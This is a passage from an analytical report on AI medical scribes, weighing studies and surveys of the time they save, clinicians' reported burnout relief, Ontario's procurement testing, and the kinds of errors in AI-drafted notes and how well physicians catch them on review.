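Consultations were 61 seconds shorter with the scribe, almost exactly the difference in Toronto, and again not statistically significant. The Singapore estimate was also a reduction, of about 40 seconds. A small real reduction is therefore possible, but the Dutch estimate moved closer to zero when the team adjusted for the reasons patients came in. The doctors said they had often typed while the patient was undressing for an examination, and with a scribe they spent that time waiting, which helps explain why less documentation did not clearly shorten the visit.

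### Longer notes

Scribes tend to produce longer notes than clinicians write, even when they save time. In the Netherlands, the plan section grew by 57%, the assessment by 19% and the patient's own account by 15%. The examination section did not grow significantly.

The Dutch doctors' notes became longer with the scribe. A researcher counted the clinically relevant items in them and found 18% more about the plan and 12% more about the features of the complaint, such as where it was and when it began. Examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature, fell by 20%, because the doctors had not said enough of them aloud for the scribe to record and did not fully make up for this by typing.

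Notes also grew longer in other settings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (2025), a review of six studies, reports increases of 30 to 50 words per note, or 542 characters in one case. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a quality improvement study in which median documentation time fell modestly and notes got longer. Several studies in *For the record* found that clinicians typed a smaller share of the text as the notes grew.

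None of these measures counts the time of the next person to read the note. A specialist or a covering colleague may have to search a longer text for the information they need, and that extra time is recorded in their own log, if at all. The clinician who used the scribe may also spend longer reading the note when the patient returns. Reading earlier notes could be one reason why total EMR time in the *JAMA* study fell by slightly less than documentation time, although the intervals overlap and the difference may be chance.

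### What happens to the saved minutes

In the *JAMA* study, weekly visits fell less among adopters (from 28.2 to 26.8) than among non-adopters (from 26.3 to 24.5). The "additional" 0.49 visits a week, an increase of 1.7%, is the adjusted difference between those changes. Rotenstein and colleagues valued it at $167 a month per clinician at Medicare rates.

An extra half visit a week uses little of the time saved. If an appointment lasts 30 minutes, half a visit takes 15 minutes, and the scribe saves about that much documentation time in every eight hours of appointments. The specialties with the biggest time savings did not gain the most visits. Primary care clinicians saved twice as much documentation time as medical specialists, but only the specialists had a statistically significant increase in visits. None of the institutions required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe,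 so some of the extra visits may have filled gaps in the schedule.

Emergency departments cannot book patients in advance, but physicians who finish notes sooner could in principle see the next patient sooner. Mass General Brigham researchers examined more than 198,000 encounters in four emergency departments and reported in *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) that the median documentation time per note was 1.6 minutes shorter with an AI scribe and 3.3 minutes shorter with a human one. Neither kind of scribe increased how much work physicians did per hour. Physicians used the AI scribe in only 4.3% of encounters, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if every physician used one.

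The logs contain little evidence that clinicians used the saved time to rest. After-hours work in the *JAMA* study fell by 3.1 minutes per eight hours of appointments, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of 0.5. The reduction was statistically significant in some of the team's alternative analyses, and in the main analysis for women and for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Logs also cannot distinguish 15 free minutes at lunch from 15 minutes on the phone to a pharmacy.

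The best evidence that patients get the saved time comes from Singapore, where eight of nine clinicians looked at their patients for a larger share of the consultation when using a scribe. Multiplying the average shares by the average consultation lengths gives about 8.0 minutes of eye contact without a scribe and 8.4 with one, a gain of roughly 24 seconds. Time spent looking elsewhere fell by a minute. Clinicians knew that someone in the room was recording where they looked, which may have encouraged them to look at their patients more. Still, of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27 said the physician had focused on them more.

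Dutch patients rated communication about the same with and without a scribe. Almost all of the Dutch doctors said they barely typed during consultations anyway, so, unlike in Toronto, a scribe could not reduce typing much.

Clinic managers partly decide whether the time saved goes to patients. In a commentary on the *JAMA* study, researchers at Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer and health system, warned that health systems "risk squandering the benefits" if they use the saved time for more visits to pay for the software. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes their argument that better care, lower staff turnover and fewer costly errors could also justify the expense. The *JAMA* study did not measure any of these three outcomes.

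One Dutch doctor reported using the time to deal with more complaints in the same consultation, and others used it for running the practice. Across all 12 doctors, the number of complaints per consultation hardly changed, at 1.26 before the scribe and 1.25 with it.

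## What clinicians report about workload and burnout

The University of Toronto ran a headline that AI scribes could "help ease burnout," but the study measured only time. Younan's original headline, three weeks earlier, had mentioned only time and administrative burden. Murray told the university that burnout motivated the research, since administrative tasks contribute to it and her team wants to reduce that strain.

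For saved time to reduce burnout, less typing must shorten the time a physician spends on notes, and that must let her finish earlier or stop charting in the evening, leaving her less exhausted. The Toronto cameras measured the drop in typing and, less directly, the drop in time spent on notes. American computer logs also suggest that notes take less time, but they show no clear drop in after-hours work. Exhaustion scores improved in the randomised trials, even among the UCLA physicians whose scribe saved no measurable time.

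Scribes might also make visits less tiring for clinicians without saving any time. Logs and cameras don't record how tired clinicians feel, so researchers have to ask them, and most of what researchers know comes from surveys without a control group.

### The Ontario survey

In the 2024 provincial evaluation, clinicians described their working week before they got a scribe and again after using it. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation analysed the answers of 152 clinicians, 128 of them family physicians.

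| Hours per week | Before | After | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 36.9 | 34.7 | .069 |
| Administrative tasks | 14.3 | 11.0 | < .05 |
| Administrative tasks after hours | 9.4 | 6.4 | < .05 |
| Other duties | 5.1 | 5.3 | .305 |

The administrative total appears to include the after-hours tasks. If so, nearly all of the 3.3-hour saving came from time outside clinic hours.

Among the clinicians, 75.7% reported a lower cognitive load (less mental effort) during visits. Stress or burnout fell for 55.3%, by their own account, and the same share reported a better work-life balance. The burnout figure relies on clinicians' own judgement of how they had changed and combines burnout with ordinary stress, so it doesn't measure how many were burned out before or after.

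Few clinicians dropped out. The response rate was 98.8% for the first survey and 98.1% for the second, and the analysis includes 152 of the 162 clinicians who enrolled. The evaluators were more concerned about the volunteers' enthusiasm for the technology and their skill with computers, since about half described themselves as expert EMR users. They also warned that the hours were self-reported and should be checked by observing real practices. On the other hand, they thought three and a half months might have been too short for clinicians to get the full benefit.

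The evaluation's usage data suggest that the scribes cannot account for all of the reported saving. The 152 clinicians used them in 17,415 visits, about 115 each, or about nine a week over the three-month licence. To save 3.3 hours a week, a clinician would have to save 22 minutes in every visit with a scribe, which is longer than the average simulated visit in the laboratory. Physicians there needed less than six minutes for all their work on a note without a scribe.

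Some clinicians in the survey had been writing notes weeks late, which probably takes longer, and use may have been higher than average by the time of the second survey. Neither seems enough to explain such a large gap. The evaluators described the laboratory data as consistent with the survey, but the two match only in the direction of the change, not its size.

A lighter workload might explain part of the difference. Reported time on patient care fell by 2.2 hours a week, and clinicians who see fewer patients have less paperwork with or without a scribe. If administrative work is proportional to patient care, this would account for about 50 minutes of the 3.3-hour difference. However, the fall in patient care could be due to chance.

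The prices clinicians were willing to pay were also low for the hours they reported saving. A licence normally cost $135 to $400 a month, but only 6.6% would have paid more than $100, and 22% would have used a scribe only if it were free. At $100 a month, a clinician who saved 3.3 hours a week would pay about $7 for each hour saved, far less than an hour of a physician's time is worth. Some clinicians may not have fully believed their own estimates. But they also had a reason to name a low price, because the evaluation could lead to public funding, and many in community health centres said they could not afford a licence without a subsidy.

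### The national programme

The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation also evaluated Canada Health Infoway's national programme, which gave clinicians free one-year licences. Canada Health Infoway (2026) announced the six-month findings on 23 June. The evaluation covered all 12,019 enrolled clinicians, but the findings on workload come only from those who answered the surveys.

After six months, respondents reported saving an average of 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly one hour after hours. Nearly 70% reported less administrative burden, and almost 80% reported a lower cognitive load. The announcement contains no figure for burnout.

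The total saving of about two hours a week is lower than Ontario's 3.3 hours and easier to believe. In February 2026, clinicians used the scribes in more than 1.22 million visits, and over 7,400 clinicians used one at least ten times. That is roughly 41 visits a week for each of these active users, so saving two hours a week would mean saving about three minutes per visit. If the respondents were mostly heavy users, the saving per visit would be smaller.

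More than a third of the 12,019 enrolled clinicians were not active users in February, so multiplying that number by two hours would not give a reliable total for the time saved. *Infoway's National AI Scribe Program Results Are In*, a summary by Empathia, one of the programme's nine approved vendors, reports that about a third of clinicians accounted for 85% of the visits with a scribe. If active users saved two hours and clinicians who rarely used their scribe saved nothing, the average across everyone enrolled would be about an hour and a quarter.

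#### How many clinicians answered

There were three rounds of surveys. *Inside Canada's Largest AI Scribe Evaluation* (2026), from another vendor, Tali AI, reports 2,658 respondents in the first round, which took place before clinicians got a scribe. That is 22% of the final enrolment, or 25% of the 10,554 clinicians who had enrolled by 10 September 2025. Neither percentage is a true response rate, which would require the number of clinicians invited. Neither Infoway's announcement nor the vendors' summaries give the number of respondents for the later rounds.

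The missing numbers matter most for the improvement in how promptly clinicians finished their notes. Same-day completion rose from 55.9% to nearly 75%, and delayed documentation fell from 9.8% to under 3%. Infoway does not say whether these are percentages of clinicians or of notes. If they are percentages of clinicians, and different people answered each round, some of the change could come from clinicians who finish notes late not answering the later surveys. For drop-out to explain the whole rise, clinicians who already finished their notes the same day would have to be about 2.4 times as likely as the others to answer at six months. That seems unlikely, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. EMR logs record when a clinician signs each note, so they could be used to settle the question.

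Early results from the same programme were more favourable. According to Canada Health Infoway's programme page, which draws on an interim report, 89% of respondents reported less administrative work and 85% reported lower cognitive burden. After six months, the figures were nearly 70% and almost 80%. The questions may have differed, the first clinicians to sign up and respond may have been the keenest, or some of the enthusiasm may have worn off.

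Canada Health Infoway's full evaluation, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden*, describes the evaluators as independent but working in line with Infoway's own measurement framework. Infoway therefore had a say in what they measured, which is normal for a commissioned evaluation and does not imply that it influenced the answers.

#### Comparing the Canadian estimates

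Other Canadian surveys produced higher estimates. In Doctors of BC's *AI Scribes Burden Pilot*, family physicians in British Columbia estimated that they saved 2.7 hours a week. In the 2026 survey by the Canadian Medical Association and CFIB, physicians reported saving 64 minutes a day. The College of Family Physicians of Canada equates this to five hours a week, or enough time to see four more patients a day.

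| Source of the estimate | Hours saved per week | Of which after hours |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Medical Association and CFIB survey | 5 | not given |
| Centre for Digital Health Evaluation, Ontario | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Doctors of BC | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Canada Health Infoway, national programme | about 2.1 | nearly 1 |

In the American log study by Rotenstein and colleagues, primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of documentation per eight hours of appointments. At that rate, a clinician with 36.9 hours of patient care a week, the Ontario average, would save about two hours a week, almost exactly the national programme's figure. The agreement may be partly luck, because the software and health systems differ and patient care includes more than scheduled appointments. Saving five hours, the highest estimate, would require more than twice the rate found in the logs.

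The gap between logs and surveys is wider for after-hours work. Across all specialties in the American study, after-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes per eight hours of appointments, a change that could be due to chance. That would be about 14 minutes a week for the same Ontario clinician, compared with nearly an hour in the national programme and three hours in the Ontario survey. The Canadian clinicians may have had more evening charting to cut. But people can also easily interpret "after hours" loosely, for instance by counting a late finish at the clinic, whereas a log applies the same rule to everyone.

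### General practitioners in Britain

British general practitioners (GPs) reported benefits too, but most described them as slight. Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 GPs for *Ambient AI in Primary Care* in August 2025 through Doctors.net.uk, a professional website. Of these, 141 (14%) were using a scribe, another 39% intended to start soon, and 46% had no plans to.

Of the 141 users, 80% reported spending less time on documentation, with 30% saying the time had greatly decreased and 50% saying it had slightly decreased. About 13% noticed no change and 8% reported spending more time. For cognitive load, 20% reported a significant decrease, 50% some decrease, 28% no change and 2% an increase. Blease and colleagues did not ask for hours, so the answers cannot be converted into a weekly saving.

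In the survey, 27% of users reported some degree of burnout. This figure does not show whether scribes reduce burnout, because only users answered the question and they answered it once, leaving no non-users or earlier score for comparison. Users were also more often practice partners and less often locums (doctors who fill in temporarily) than other GPs, and either difference could affect burnout.

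Blease and colleagues emailed 2,855 GPs, of whom 601 (21%) completed the survey. The other 402 respondents came through the website's homepage, and nobody recorded how many people saw the invitation there. GPs with strong opinions about scribes, good or bad, were probably more likely to click on it.

A survey of current users also leaves out people who tried a scribe and gave it up. Suppose 200 GPs try one, 140 like it and keep using it, and 60 stop. A survey of users a year later would include only the 140, nearly all of them satisfied, even though three in ten of the GPs who tried the scribe had rejected it. The Ontario evaluation largely avoided this problem by following up almost everyone who enrolled.

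### Burnout before and after

Some of the largest reported effects on burnout come from American hospitals that surveyed clinicians before they got a scribe and again weeks later. *Evidence Mounts That AI Scribes Benefit Clinicians Including Decreased Burnout* (Cheney, 2025) describes a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. At Mass General Brigham, the share fell by 21.2 percentage points over 84 days, according to *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

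Without a control group, nobody knows how much burnout would have fallen anyway. Some clinicians may have volunteered during an unusually bad month, and staffing changes, holidays or a quieter season can also reduce burnout.

Thirty days is also short enough that the novelty of the software could affect the answers, and volunteers know which answers would help them keep using it.

Non-response adds further uncertainty. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that 90.9% of survey respondents would be disappointed to lose their scribe, but only 209 clinicians responded, 22.1% of those surveyed. The 190 or so who would be disappointed make up 20% of everyone surveyed, so the true share could be anywhere between 20% and 98%, depending on what the non-respondents thought. It is probably well above 20%, since busy people also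 ignore surveys about products they like. Still, the system's records suggest less enthusiasm than the survey does, because ten weeks after launch clinicians had used the scribe for only 20.1% of visit notes.

The survey by Sanmark and colleagues covered an even smaller share of users. They had editing data from 1,295 clinicians but before-and-after answers from only 177, all of whom had fully adopted the software. Those answers may describe committed users well, but they are a poor guide to what the average clinician with a software licence would experience.

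### Remembered time and recorded time

Clinicians who answer surveys honestly may still misjudge their time. A physician who reports spending 14 hours a week on administration is estimating a typical week from memory. When she answers again three months later, she may remember a few evenings when she got home early better than the ordinary ones. To say how much time the scribe has saved, she also has to imagine how long the same notes would have taken without it.

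In a January 2026 study, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared physicians' impressions of their documentation time with the actual time. The vast majority of physicians using a scribe felt they spent less time on documentation, according to *Aris Oates, MD*, an AJMC page listing one of the researchers' articles. Those who had spent relatively long on documentation beforehand saved the most time, though some of them may just have been returning to their usual pace. A physician who was already quick might therefore feel that the scribe saves time even if her logged time changes little.

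Recall error can also make clinicians underestimate the time a scribe saves, because once they are used to it they may forget how long notes took before. But the Canadian surveys and the American logs suggest that overestimates are more common, or at least larger.

### Why relief may be real when few minutes are saved

An AI scribe can make physicians feel much better about their work even if it shortens each note by only a few minutes, partly because they can finish notes sooner. One family physician told the Ontario evaluators about sometimes completing notes weeks or months after the visit, and called the situation "horrendous". With a scribe, this physician could usually finish the note and billing straight away, without having to remember the visit or worry about a backlog. Murray similarly suggested to the University of Toronto that faster documentation would spare physicians the mental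 work of recalling appointments from days before.

This explanation fits the national programme's results, where delayed notes fell by a lot compared with the two hours saved. It would also explain why clinicians who were behind on their charts might value a scribe more than colleagues who were not. The Ontario evaluators saw the benefit vary in this way. Clinicians who struggled to finish notes got more complete ones, diligent note-takers who worked in the evenings had less work, and others were mainly freer to concentrate on the patient.

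That last benefit does not depend on saving time. Another Ontario physician wrote that the relief was "not just the time saving" but also being able to engage with patients without the frustration of typing. A British GP also valued being able to concentrate on the patient instead of the keyboard.

The timing of the saved minutes also matters. Physicians who chart for half an hour less at night can spend that time with their families, whereas half an hour freed between appointments may go to phone calls. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) reported that physicians in the Ontario project had started volunteering in their communities again and were "getting closer to their kids". In the national programme, however, only about a fifth of respondents used the saved time for a more sustainable work-life balance, according to Empathia. Clinicians also spent it on other administrative tasks and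 on offering same-day or next-day appointments, uses that may benefit patients but leave physicians just as busy.

Some clinicians thought a scribe would affect how long they stayed in the profession. After using one, an Ontario family physician with more than 20 years in practice decided to continue for at least another ten. In the British survey, a GP who called scribes "great" expected to leave the NHS because his had been "pulled", apparently meaning withdrawn. Two months earlier, NHS England had told staff to stop using scribes not registered as medical devices. A few minutes saved per day would not easily explain these intentions, but they come from only two people, and nobody has yet shown that scribes keep physicians in practice. Staff records could eventually show whether clinicians with a scribe stay longer.

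## Errors in the notes and the work of checking them

A scribe saves time only if the physician can check and correct its draft faster than she could write the note herself. In the simulated visits, physicians with a scribe saved the note an average of 209 seconds after the conversation ended. Murray and colleagues have not yet published their assessment of those notes, so it is unclear whether that was long enough to make any necessary corrections.

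Checking can take much longer. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If the Toronto physicians had needed that long, plus the 29-second wait for the draft, each note would have taken them about 299 seconds, compared with 349 without a scribe, a saving of 14% instead of 40%. The drafts in those simulations may have been longer or worse, but the time saved depends on how much correction a draft needs and how carefully the physician reads it.

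### Kinds of error

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. Most of the consultations were British and American recordings, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The table uses the study's four classes of error. Its last example comes from the Toronto team's earlier comparison of scribes, and the others come from Fox and colleagues.

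| Type of error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Relevant information from the visit is missing | The clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note contains a prescription and no allergy status |
| Addition, including hallucination | The note contains something nobody said or did | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug |
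| Wrong output | The note gets something from the visit wrong | The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The information does not belong where it appears | Information appears in the objective part of a SOAP note although nobody examined the patient |

Some errors look plausible. Two of the three scribes produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations. In another case, the note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the clinician still had to arrange it. A colleague who reads that note may assume someone has already looked at the result.

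Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). They used language models to do most of the checking. One model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements, which left 618. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of the 21 in one sample, and a clinician with no role in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

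The two clinicians also checked 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. The strict procedure may therefore miss many real errors, although people asked to check a suspected error may be inclined to agree that it is one.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of the notes, the share containing an error ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the 31.3% figure to 24.8%.

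### Six scribes on the same recordings

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 study by the same team, is the closest available check on the software in the Toronto simulations. It compared six scribes, three of which the physicians used in the simulated visits. Four researchers played each scribe recordings of four consultations from the College of Family Physicians of Canada's examination material. They compared the output with a word-for-word transcript, detailed case notes and a physician's note, and rated it poor, good or excellent. Family physicians reviewed the ratings.

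Five of the six scribes produced a note for a 15-minute consultation in 21 to 54 seconds, and the sixth took 1 minute 40 seconds. The researchers rated three scribes' notes as excellent and three as good. "Excellent" meant strong compared with the other products, and none of the six was consistently error-free.

All six AI scribes left something out, most often details of the current illness or the patient's social circumstances or lifestyle. One consistently left out new social details that were directly relevant to the patient's complaint. Three left out dietary information, which mattered less because it might already have been in the chart.

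Three scribes also replaced specific medical terms with vaguer ones. For example, "Colles fracture", a break near the wrist, became "fracture" or even "dog fracture". A physician would notice "dog fracture" at once but could easily miss that "fracture" alone omits the type of break.

The researchers then made the recordings harder for the scribes to process. All six scribes ignored noises such as typing and shuffling paper, but one put information from an interruption into the medical note. When more than two people spoke, two scribes attributed a third person's statements to the patient. This could cause problems in visits with a parent or caregiver, who may describe different symptoms than the patient does.

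None of the six scribes got a medication name wrong. However, the recordings are publicly available, and the team acknowledged that vendors might have trained their software on similar material, so the scribes may have done better than they would with an unfamiliar patient.

### The Auditor General's report

A test of more products had worse results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (special report, 12 May 2026) examined how the province had approved 20 scribe vendors. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had given every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed the notes.

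All 20 approved products made at least one kind of error:

- 9 hallucinated, for example by adding a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found", neither of which came up in the recordings
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of those did so in both

These figures count products rather than errors. A scribe that made one mistake in two notes counts the same as one that made ten, so the finding that 12 products recorded a wrong drug does not mean that 60% of prescriptions would be wrong. Several products may also have got the same hard-to-hear drug name wrong.

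The test let vendors make their scribes look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and chosen the best result.

#### How accuracy counted in the scoring

In the scored stage of the procurement, accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%) and a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 points for accuracy and 136 for their presence in Ontario.

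A bidder needed 371 of 530 points, with no minimum for any single criterion. It could have scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security and still reached 437 points with full marks elsewhere. Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a bidder that got none of them would have needed full marks on everything else.

The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave them enough weight. But in the mandatory stage, vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements, including the one for comprehensive notes, so Supply Ontario's argument depends on those declarations being true.

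Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to require evidence of bias testing. It said it would consider live demonstrations and would work with vendors to find out whether scribes could require physicians to confirm that they had reviewed each note. Canada Health Infoway's national programme had already used live demonstrations in choosing its vendors, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

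#### Doctors' replies

According to Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, physicians objected that the test looked at drafts, which they are expected to correct. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop an AI scribe, also pointed out that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since then.

Li is right that the results are old, but newer software still makes the same kinds of mistakes. Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026 and found wrong drugs, invented findings and missing allergies in them. The two tests used different recordings and standards, so they cannot show how much the error rate has fallen.

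Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes, thought the coverage had focused on the wrong problem. In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, published in Healthy Debate, they argue that the most important finding was that Supply Ontario relied on what vendors said about their own products. Their criticism holds even if today's scribes are much better, because a purchaser that relies on vendors' claims cannot tell which scribes have improved.

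The Auditor General cited Britain as an example of stronger rules because NHS England tells health organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient body Healthwatch England found both kinds of error, and that none of the 27 scribes in use falls under medical device regulation. Either health organisations have not followed the guidance, or registration involves too little scrutiny to count as regulation.

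### Blinded comparisons with human notes

Physicians make mistakes in their own notes too. In two studies published in April 2026, raters scored notes by AI scribes and by people without knowing which was which, and the studies reached different conclusions.

Both studies used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score a note from one to five on each of ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and freedom from hallucination, so the total ranges from 10 to 50.

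Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers on five simulated primary care visits for the American Veterans Health Administration. According to NEJM Clinician, three clinicians wrote notes from the recording of each visit, and six raters scored each note. The human notes scored higher in all five visits. The difference was statistically significant in three, and EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* gives the average scores for those visits.

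| Simulated visit | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Low back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain, with clinician and patient wearing masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 |

In the other two visits, one or both speakers had an accent. When the researchers combined the visits, the scribes scored lower on all ten qualities, especially thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

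In an Australian study, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two experienced GPs saw four actors while four commercial scribes ran in the background. Three other GPs watched videos of the consultations and rated the 20 notes. The GPs' own notes scored lowest, with an average of 38, while the scribes' averages ranged from 40 to 45.

The difference in overall scores was not statistically significant (P = .071). The test was for any difference among the five sets of notes, not specifically for whether the scribes did better than the GPs. Based on the published figures, it also appears to have treated all 60 ratings as unrelated, although they came from only three raters. As in the Toronto analysis, this can make a consistent difference harder to detect.

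The raters disagreed a great deal. One gave the GPs' notes an average score of 27, and another gave the same notes 46. Agreement was particularly poor on hallucinations. Disagreement between raters has been a problem with this instrument before. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of 0.07, or almost none.

Some of the content rated as hallucination in the GPs' notes was probably clinically sound. One GP told the patient "let's get some blood tests done" and listed a liver function test in the note. Another note mentioned a high body mass index, though the conversation had covered only the patient's weight. Both counted as hallucinations under the rating scheme because neither detail was in the transcript, but the GP knew which test to order and could see the patient.

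The two studies probably disagree partly because people wrote the human notes under different conditions. Reddy's clinicians worked from a recording and had no patient to look after. The Australian GPs had to examine the patient, discuss treatment and type the note, as physicians without a scribe did in Toronto. Foo and colleagues' study is therefore better for comparing the drafts with what a busy physician would have written, while Reddy's better shows how far they fall short of a good note, especially in a noisy room.

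Neither study scored a scribe's note after a physician had corrected it, although the corrected note is the one that should go into the chart. It might well be better than either the scribe's draft or a note the physician typed while talking to the patient.

### More symptoms, less treatment

A study of real visits suggests that a more detailed note does not necessarily come with more treatment. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, which appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2026, compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in two Massachusetts hospital systems between February 2023 and February 2025. The researchers matched visits with an AI scribe to similar visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period with no scribe, and visits from before the hospitals introduced scribes.

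Researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to estimate how much information each note contained about psychiatric symptoms in six areas, such as mood and thinking. Notes from AI scribes scored higher in all six. Yet patients whose visits were recorded by a scribe were less likely to get a referral, a new psychiatric diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription than patients seen in the same period by physicians without one.

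The adjusted odds ratio for AI scribes was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). If 100 of every 1,000 visits without a scribe led to one of those steps, about 84 of every 1,000 visits with an AI scribe would. The ratio for human scribes was 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11), which showed no clear difference from visits without a scribe.

One possible explanation is Murray's observation that typing prompts physicians to think. But physicians with a human scribe don't type the note either, and their patients got about as much treatment as usual. The intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

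The scribe may also have recorded passing remarks about stress or tiredness that a physician would have left out because neither needed treatment. This would explain the extra symptoms but not the lower rate of treatment. The study did not assign scribes at random, and physicians who chose to use one may already have prescribed and referred less.

The result is compatible with the Auditor General's finding that 17 products missed mental health details, because an AI scribe can leave out part of what a patient says and still record more than most physicians would have typed.

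### Is a physician's review enough?

Physicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of their notes, and most defenders of scribes regard review as the main safeguard. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that physicians should add to and cut from a scribe's note as they would a medical student's. Will Falk, who wrote a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, said that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review", according to Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*.

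The comparison with a student is limited because a student who didn't catch the patient's name would normally leave a gap or ask. In the errors that Fox and colleagues verified, the scribes instead invented a name or sex, and the physician couldn't tell from the draft which details were guesses.

Review removes errors. *For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that he had corrected a draft that said a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and another that said a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to remember something that is not on the page, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

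#### How carefully physicians check

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. According to Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of the rated drafts had no serious errors. The exceptions included a draft with an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin, which nobody had prescribed.

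Physicians signed nearly 15% of the notes in the pilot unchanged. Medical Economics treats this as a warning sign, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is almost always right. The figure alone does not show that physicians were careless, since the unedited notes may have needed no edits. Physicians changed about 85% of the drafts, far more than the 5.3% with a serious error.

British GPs differ widely in how much of their AI scribes' documentation they correct. Of the 141 scribe users in the survey by Blease and colleagues, 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Forty-four percent said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

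Some of this variation comes from the kind of notes clinicians write. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily. Those whose notes required more complex reasoning, or faced more scrutiny from insurers and lawyers, said they put more effort into restoring missing details and rewriting text. Some used only the sections of the draft they trusted. Clinicians with complex or closely scrutinized notes would save less time than colleagues with simpler notes, even if the software made the same number of errors for both.

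*Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that hurried clinicians may review a note less thoroughly when it looks good enough. An error that gets into the record can spread because clinicians copy text from old notes into new ones.

#### The errors that remain

The number of errors left after review depends on two things:

errors left = errors in the drafts × share that physicians miss

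Clinicians in Canada's national programme used scribes in about 1.22 million visits in February 2026. If 5.3% of the drafts had a serious error, as at Davis, that would be about 65,000 drafts. Physicians would sign about 6,500 notes with a serious error if they missed one in ten of those errors, or about 650 if they missed one in a hundred.

This is only an illustration, because the 5.3% comes from a small sample of notes that physicians in one American health system made with 2024 software and rated themselves. Physicians also make serious errors when they write notes unaided, so the remaining mistakes would not all be extra harm caused by the scribe. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of scribes' notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

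The disagreement over review is largely about the share of errors that physicians miss. None of these studies measures it, and neither did the UCLA trial, which relied on the errors that physicians noticed. Researchers could measure it by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many of the errors physicians correct, preferably at the end of a busy clinic.

The sign-off step that the Auditor General recommended would record that a physician had confirmed her review, but it would not show whether she had read the note, because she could click the button without reading it. The step might still remind some physicians to read the note.

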